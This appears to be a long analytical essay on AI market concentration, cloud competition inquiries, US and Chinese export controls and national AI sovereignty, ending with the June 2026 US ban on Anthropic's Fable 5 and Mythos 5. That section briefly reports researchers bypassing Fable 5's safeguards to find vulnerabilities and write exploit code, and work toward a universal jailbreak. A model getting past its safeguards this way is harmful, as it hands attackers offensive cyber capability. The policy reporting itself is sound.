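Better evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU users. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration among vendors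 rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had both faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave, and that new apps then entered at half the previous rate.

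These studies support the claim that a broad rule can hurt small firms. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, however small, so its closest equivalent in AI is the EU's regime for high-risk uses. The studies are much weaker evidence about the American state laws, which apply to a handful of developers.

Compliance costs also can't explain how frontier AI became concentrated. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a highly concentrated market in January 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's SB 53 took effect. It attributed the concentration to economies of scale and high development costs.

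### How thresholds protect small firms

California and New York spare small firms their heaviest duties, which apply only above 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would be far below both thresholds.

The compute test alone exempts most small firms. Training Alder's model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost about $210 million to rent at $2.50 an hour. A company with that much to spend can probably afford a compliance team.

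The protection is weakest for mid-sized challengers. If crossing the revenue limit adds $25 million in annual costs, a company with $500 million in revenue pays 5% of it, about 40 times the share Alder pays. Such companies are also the most likely to take customers from Alder. Legislators could phase in the duties as revenue grows, but mid-sized companies would then have lighter duties even if their models were just as dangerous as a large company's.

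Thresholds can also miss capable models. Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A developer could then match Alder's model with less than 10^26 operations after about two months, and with less than the EU's 10^25 after about two years and three months. DeepSeek-V3 was already a strong model well below both limits. The revenue test creates another gap, because a laboratory with $5 billion from investors but no sales could train a model as large as Alder's and avoid the heaviest state duties.

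Lowering the compute threshold would cover more cheap models but also more small developers. The EU can avoid some of this trade-off by designating individual models.

Another way to spare small firms is to regulate the developers of general-purpose models instead of the businesses that adapt them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a general-purpose developer that builds the technology and a specialist that adapts it. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the developer can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. Stronger standards for both companies can leave each better off. The model does not measure how large these effects are in practice, but it gives reason to doubt that regulating only the uses of AI is easier on small businesses.

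Well-designed thresholds therefore answer much of the entrenchment argument as it applies to frontier safety law. They don't make the largest companies any smaller.

### What competition law can do

Safety law changes what Alder may do with its models and chips, while competition law can also change who can use them and, less often, who owns them.

Merger control lets an authority review a purchase, such as Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face, and block it or attach conditions. But it applies only when companies combine, and the hyperscalers are growing mainly by building rather than buying other companies.

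Partnerships can also escape merger review. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it couldn't investigate Amazon's investment in Anthropic as a merger, partly because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. In 2025 it declined to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

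Conduct rules apply even when companies are not merging. An authority might ban a cloud company from charging rivals more for its software than it charges its own customers. Interoperability rules require different companies' products to work together, and portability rules let customers take their data elsewhere. Both make it easier to leave a supplier.

Competition law can also hinder work on safety. If three laboratories agreed to delay a dangerous type of model, a competition authority might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from working together on safety, and quotes Anthropic asking for clearer rules. A narrow exemption for safety work would help, as long as the companies couldn't use it to fix prices or keep out rivals.

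### The American study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

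The developers had to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services. If a cloud company invested $1 billion on condition that the developer spent $700 million of it on the company's cloud services, the company would recover most of its cash as revenue and keep its stake in the developer. Rival cloud companies could not bid for that $700 million.

The agreements also gave the cloud companies rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation and exclusivity. FTC staff warned that the cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing power and use confidential information to build competing products, and that their partners might find it harder to switch clouds. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in a press release that such partnerships could deprive start-ups of key inputs.

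The staff stressed that the study wasn't a formal legal or economic analysis, and it didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. Since then, the two developers have become less dependent on their original partners by also renting from other companies. But unlike most start-ups, both are large enough to bargain with several cloud companies at once.

The FTC has continued a separate investigation into whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of business computing through its cloud software and AI products. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* reported in February 2026 that the agency had demanded information from at least half a dozen competitors.

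### The British and European cloud inquiries

The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each supplied 30–40% of basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google supplied 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, partly because of technical differences and the egress fees that cloud companies charge for moving data out. The CMA also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made its software more expensive or less useful on rival clouds.

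UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding conduct requirements. The group called this the only remedy that could effectively address all the problems. Eight months later the board chose a milder course. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the two companies offered to drop egress fees for customers who switch, reduce them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and Google's. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* notes that these commitments are non-binding.

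This evidence fits a cautious regulator at least as well as a captured one. The case for capture is that some smaller providers had complained that the largest cloud companies had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, and that the government had told the CMA to use its powers in support of growth. But Doug Gurr, the CMA's chair and a former head of Amazon's UK business, recused himself from the decision, and the board kept the option of formal action. Voluntary changes also reached customers sooner than a long investigation would have.

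The CMA has since become somewhat tougher. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software because the company had made no material progress on licensing. In October it proposed to designate Microsoft. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling. The CMA also thinks that AWS and Microsoft can do more on cloud services, and in November it began gathering evidence about some of the remaining technical barriers, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

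The EU has gone further. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services with that status. The companies have six months to comply and can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. According to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026), gatekeepers must allow continuous data portability and let users switch between software services on their platforms.

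Both cloud services had previously escaped designation because of the Act's user thresholds. The Act normally requires 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, but cloud companies sell mainly through business contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission had to investigate for more than a year to designate the two largest providers. A separate inquiry is still under way into whether the Act suits cloud computing at all, and Kirkwood notes that few of the Act's rules were written with cloud services in mind.

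### Effects on compute concentration

These inquiries mostly concern ordinary cloud services, such as storing data and running business applications. In 2025 the CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud, and that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented specialised AI hardware. Easier switching would help those developers less while chips are scarce, because the right to leave Azure is of little use if no other cloud has spare capacity. A customer who moves from Azure to AWS also still depends on a hyperscaler.

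| Tool | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety law | Conduct, and sometimes access to a dangerous model | Ownership of compute, and income apart from fines |
| Merger control | Future ownership, by blocking a purchase or attaching conditions | Growth through building, and most existing ownership |
| EU gatekeeper rules for cloud | Conduct, and access through easier switching | Ownership of data centres, and most of the income from them |
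| UK cloud commitments | Access, and a little income through lower egress fees | Ownership, and Microsoft's licensing terms |
| FTC partnership study | Public knowledge of the contracts | Ownership, access, conduct and income |

Competition law can go as far as breaking up a company, but neither the British measures nor the EU's designations do so.

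## What do nationalist programmes propose, and what do they assume?

Nationalists ask which government the large cloud companies answer to. Many would accept a dominant company if it were their own country's, even if competition authorities thought it controlled too much of the cloud.

Nationalists argue that the countries with the best AI will be stronger and richer, because AI can find weaknesses in an enemy's software, help to design weapons and raise productivity across an economy. A country that buys its AI abroad gets some of these benefits, but a foreign government can threaten to cut it off. They therefore want the state to secure its own supply of chips, energy and models, and to deny the most important parts to its rivals.

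Securing a supply of AI chips and denying them to others need separate justifications. A country that fears being cut off has a reason to secure its own supply even if it has no enemies. Denying chips to a rival makes sense only if the rival's gains harm the country that withholds them, which is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for new medicines. The same chips can be used for both, so withholding them blocks harmless uses along with harmful ones.

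### American exports and American controls

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. The plan recommended more than 90 federal actions, including lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and wider use of AI in the armed forces. It also encouraged open-weight models, partly because American ones could become the world's standard. It called for selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries.

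An executive order of the same month created the American AI Exports Program to organise these sales. A group of companies proposes a full package of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. The group names the countries it hopes to sell to and explains who would build, own and operate the data centres. If the Commerce Department selects the package, the group can seek federal loans, guarantees and other help. Buyers get a working system sooner than they could assemble one, but may find the American parts hard to replace later. The programme widens access to compute but does not require its ownership to change.

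The controls began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS refined the rules over the next two years. As CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains, they also cover foreign-made products if their production involves certain American technology or software. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

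The administration later loosened the controls for some chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Sales of each chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment. BIS also requires applicants to list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

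Supporters of chip sales to China want to keep Beijing dependent on American technology, according to Bresnick's summary of their case in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). They add that restrictions would speed up China's efforts to replace that technology. American Compass, a conservative think tank, rejects this reasoning in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, arguing that the United States has already lost one industry after another to China by following it. It would ban all sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese entities, require chips to verify their location, and spend more on enforcement.

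The Berlin think tank MERICS finds that Beijing is increasingly planning for self-reliance in AI, so China will probably buy American chips only until it can replace them, rather than depend on them permanently. American sales could still delay the replacement, because Chinese chipmakers would have fewer guaranteed customers.

### How the remote-access rule reaches other countries

If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 Nvidia chips and rented them over the internet to a laboratory in Beijing, the chips would never enter China or belong to a Chinese company. Lawyers disagree about how far the earlier controls covered this arrangement. BIS filed a rule on 16 November 2026 that covers it explicitly and took effect three days later.

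The rule works through the supply of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those countries. The Malaysian company's location and ownership therefore don't matter if its customer is Chinese.

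Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a threshold that allows modest training runs but not frontier ones. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3 on a Chinese-market version of the H100. On 760 such chips, that training would take about five months, while the larger of Alder's two models, which needed 83 million chip-hours, would take over 12 years.

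Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- Data centres count together if they share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator can't simply split a Chinese customer's chips between two linked buildings.
- An operator that buys chips for Malaysian banks and later switches them to a Beijing laboratory may need a licence when it makes the switch.
- Putting American chips inside a foreign-made server doesn't remove them from the rule, however small their share of its value.
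- A data centre that already serves such customers above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Much of the rule's force abroad comes from the threat of losing future supplies. American officials cannot easily inspect every server in Malaysia, but few data-centre companies would risk losing access to Nvidia's chips.

BIS also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a risk that buyers there would divert the chips. It made an exception for qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The requirements were aimed at China, but they may also help American hyperscalers increase their share of the world's compute.

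### China's open models and its draft controls

Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* describes a Chinese programme that extends from chips to applications. Through national plans, including the "AI Plus" initiative, China aims to use AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government. The state also directs scarce resources. MERICS describes an infrastructure project to allocate computing power for model training more efficiently, partly in response to American controls. The state-backed Peng Cheng Lab brings companies and researchers together for some of this work.

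Chinese companies have released many of the best open-weight models with their government's encouragement, even though it values control. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains open release as a hedge against American bans on computing exports. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy enough chips to serve customers worldwide can still publish its weights, and customers can run the models on their own hardware. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping, China's leader, as saying in July 2026 that the country must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

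Beijing also cares about security, which becomes harder to reconcile with openness as models improve, because the government cannot recall downloaded weights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this argument in July (CNAS, 2026). It noted reports that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release.

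On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, including 23 in AI and others in biotechnology and solar power. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model used at least 10^26 training operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten by capability. Training on data that the state classes as important would also trigger the requirement. California uses the same compute threshold to decide which developers must disclose their risks.

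The draft distinguishes between ways of giving foreigners access:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Serving foreign users through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Sharing technology that is already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Other exports of open-source technology | Simplified licence |
| Running a Chinese company's own computing centre abroad | Simplified licence |
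| Installing an unpublished restricted model on foreign premises | Licence |
| Selling restricted technology, or control of the company that owns it, to a foreign buyer | Licence |
| Exporting the core technology of a model trained on the most sensitive state data | Banned |

Most foreign customers would therefore notice little at first. Rong points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their published versions would be exempt because they are already public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, would be exempt for the same reason despite ranking in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the size limit, but it is closed, so it would not be exempt.

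The next generation of models matters more, and an exemption for technology that is already public does not clearly protect an unreleased model. A simplified licence could be a formality or could give officials a veto just before the weights went online. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a possible retreat from openness, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, had already predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

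A columnist in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) thinks Beijing is making clear that it can close off the supply, but is not doing so now. The draft fits that view better. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse, such as automated malware. Consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers in advance, so the government already knows about those transfers before they happen.

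### Sovereignty for countries that depend on both

Few other countries could build every layer themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on research with the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that most governments want something closer to "AI agency", the ability to make choices that suit their national interests. They combine guaranteed access to foreign models and hardware with some domestic capacity in case that access fails.

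In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) treat sovereignty as a matter of degree across data, compute, models and norms (including local languages and values). They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country controls the most sensitive parts and accepts foreign supply for the rest. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture, though the paper gives their personal views.

Their model sets openness, *O*, between 0 for isolation and 1 for full participation in international networks. Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), so each further step adds less, while the cost of exposure to foreign suppliers is *pO*. If *α* is the weight a government gives to sovereignty and *λ* is its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

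(1 − *α*)*gk*/(1 + *kO*) = *λp*, which gives *O* = (1 − *α*)*g*/(*λp*) − 1/*k*.

With the invented values *α* = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4, *λ* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If foreign suppliers became less reliable and *p* rose to 0.8, it would fall to 0.375. Isolation would be best only if *p* reached 2, four times its starting value. The model explains why governments can move a long way towards self-supply without wanting complete self-sufficiency. Governments mostly disagree about the size of *p*, which the model can't determine. Many raised their estimates after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

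The European Union is trying to build more capacity of its own while still buying from abroad. In April 2025, the European Commission announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Act had not become law by early December 2026, because the European Parliament and the Council must first agree on a text. The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories", public-private data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If each chip equalled 2.5 H100s, all five together would equal 1.25 million H100s, about a quarter of what Google held at the end of 2025.

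India concentrates on affordable access and local languages. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about ₹100 billion, or $1.14 billion. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 averages more than that every two days. The mission subsidises computing time for start-ups and researchers, largely on chips that private cloud companies own. Private firms such as Sarvam AI build models for India's many languages, while the public Bhashini platform provides translation. Singh and Sengupta think India has made a start on data, compute and norms but has less control over models, particularly over how later updates change them.

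Saudi Arabia relies more on state ownership. Its sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, a company that builds data centres and Arabic-language models. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to somewhat under 100,000 H100s. Saudi Arabia can thus move some of the world's compute from private to state ownership, but it needs an American licence to do so.

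A coalition of such countries could try to build a "third stack" from open models and varied hardware. Stanford FSI thinks this would work only if they agreed on common standards and pooled their purchases. Each member would be tempted to leave for a better separate deal, which Washington might well offer.

### Do companies serve national aims?

A government that relies on private companies needs them to act for the country even when it costs them money. The company behind Manus, an AI agent that a team in China developed, chose not to. According to Rong, it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed in December to buy it for $2–2.5 billion. China's investment-security office had to block the sale in April 2026, after the founders had already left China, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

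The United States has had similar difficulties with its own suppliers. American authorities suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department requested records. Whatever investigators conclude, Nvidia earned money from a customer that served Chinese companies, and a chipmaker with worldwide sales will often want to sell where its government doesn't want it to.

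### Is there a race, and can a country win it?

Describing AI development as a race assumes that it has an end point, or at least that a lead can last. Brookings argues that Chinese policymakers are aiming for useful applications across the economy rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If so, the United States and China are partly pursuing different things. AsiaOne reports that they have also cooperated by agreeing to keep humans in control of nuclear-weapons decisions and, in September, setting up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI.

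How much a short lead matters depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts it at the centre of the American debate over controls. Suppose one country is six months ahead of a rival. If both improve at the same rate, the rival gets each new ability six months later. But if the leader's models double its pace while the rival's pace stays the same, the gap grows to 18 months of progress within a year. A short lead could then matter a great deal, and denying rivals chips would make sense, because running large numbers of AI researchers takes a lot of compute. If rivals could soon copy or download the leader's methods, the gap would shrink again.

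Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project, thinks it is a mistake to see the AI industry as a race between nations. Semiconductors are the world's third most traded product after oil and cars, and their supply chain runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. Data and cloud services also cross borders, and users choose from both American and Chinese systems. Because the costs and benefits do not follow national borders, he argues, firms compete in a world market.

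Nationalists can reply that a world market has chokepoints, and that states control some of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs the most popular AI chips. An American rule can therefore stop a sale between two foreign companies. According to AsiaOne's report, American chip controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead so far, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

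The reply is convincing about power, because the interdependence Mueller describes gives states their leverage. A country that needed nothing from abroad would lose nothing if foreign supplies were cut off. But other states have chokepoints too. Bresnick attributes Washington's softer line on technology partly to Beijing's controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. Stanford FSI also warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. A government might therefore gain more by threatening a ban than by imposing one.

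### Can the state be trusted with the power it gains?

Export controls let officials decide who may buy from whom, often with little public explanation. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote-access rule, though the Commerce Department issued it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department imposed the rule without the usual prior notice and comment. Companies can comment until January but must already comply. One argument for moving fast is that advance notice would have let buyers stockpile chips.

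Officials can also trade security away for other goals. CSIS says American governments used to change export controls in response to threats rather than as leverage in negotiations. Tang reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If chips are dangerous in a rival's hands, a better trade deal doesn't make them safer, so a government that bargains with the controls weakens its own argument for having them.

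Sovereignty also gives governments more power over their own citizens. A state company that hosts a country's models can keep them running when the US government objects, but it can also record what citizens ask the models and decide which answers they get.

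## Does national control reduce dependence on foreign companies and states?

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two American AI models. The ban applied to citizens of the closest US allies as well as rivals, and in practice it cut off Americans too. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

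### A voluntary review, then a compulsory ban

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. The order stated that the section on this review did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government had reportedly wanted 90 days but shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn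 on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The order made no exception for Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

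Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

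Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It found that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the ban stopped foreign hospitals and banks from using Fable 5 without keeping this ability from Chinese spies. But the government had some reason to worry about worse failures. The technology news site The Stack reported that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said nobody had yet completed one.

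### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on two legal powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, under a regulation, lets BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, tell a company privately that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

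It isn't obvious that either power covers someone in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user receives only an answer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS published opinions that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access to controlled technology under the export rules, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation also names particular countries, but the ban applied to foreigners from every country.

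The government's best argument may be that access allows distillation, and so might amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this doubtful because of how export law treats ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a runnable copy of a program doesn't count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that copy. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the ban on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

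### How the ban ended

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with government evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

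The department can impose the controls again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they skipped the review. He also said the June letter had not needed review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). A voluntary review backed by that threat works much like a licence, but it lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law could provide.

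### Three lessons from one ban

Allied governments mostly took the US ban on Anthropic's latest models as a reason to seek more national control. According to Chatham House, the EU had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the ban "another wake-up call" (quoted in Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). His point holds whether the US acted from malice, caution or error, because a country that depends on one supplier loses its service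 in each case.

Some leaders also sought a better position within the American system. At the G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on access to the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). In the same month, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals. These arrangements might have restored European access sooner, but the US government would still have controlled it.

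Liberals objected to the procedure. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but argued that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and whether officials had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

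Supporters of open weights concluded that users benefit from having a copy of a model that nobody can revoke. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could keep using it, whatever Washington, Beijing or its developer decided. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders asked the administration to lift the ban, partly because Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on rivals such as Kimi. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council feared that AI was turning from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource controlled by a few actors, and worried that officials increasingly distrusted open-weight models.

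### Who supplies a sovereign AI project?

Some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, according to Kerry. Whether a project would survive another ban depends on who supplies its chips, who runs its data centre, whose law applies to those companies and where its model comes from. Projects in Germany, the United Arab Emirates and France differ considerably on these points.

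In September 2025, the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public bodies. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run it on Microsoft's cloud technology in Germany, with German staff and under German law, and SAP planned to expand to 4,000 AI chips. OpenAI would supply the model. If the US government barred foreigners from using that model, the German operator would keep its building and chips but might not have a model it could lawfully run on them.

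Local data centres don't end dependence on foreign companies and states. The French AI and Digital Council says that hosting data and compute in France might give the country some leverage in negotiations but "would not suffice" to stop a US kill switch. Local hosting doesn't fully protect data from foreign governments either. In 2025, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement.

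Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips under American export licences. The US government could therefore give orders directly to the operators, even though the data centres are in Abu Dhabi.

Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has developed its own models with G42. Their first K2 Think model, from September 2025, adapted Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. A second version in early 2026 started from a base model that the university had trained itself, so it no longer relied on a Chinese base model, though it still needed foreign chips.

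France's Mistral comes closer to independence. It trains its own models, and in June 2025 it announced a cloud service that would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips at a site south of Paris. If the United States cut off access to American models, Mistral could still run its own, but a US ban on chip exports to France would stop it from expanding, and after a few years it would struggle to replace ageing hardware.

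| Project | Chips | Data-centre operator | Where American law applies | Model | Likely effect of another ban on American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Germany | American designs | Delos Cloud (German) | OpenAI, Microsoft and chip supplies | OpenAI's | The service loses its model |
| Stargate UAE | Nvidia | OpenAI and Oracle | Both operators and chip supplies | Mainly American | The operators must obey the ban |
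| Mistral's cloud | Nvidia | Mistral (French) | Chip supplies | Mistral's own | The service continues |

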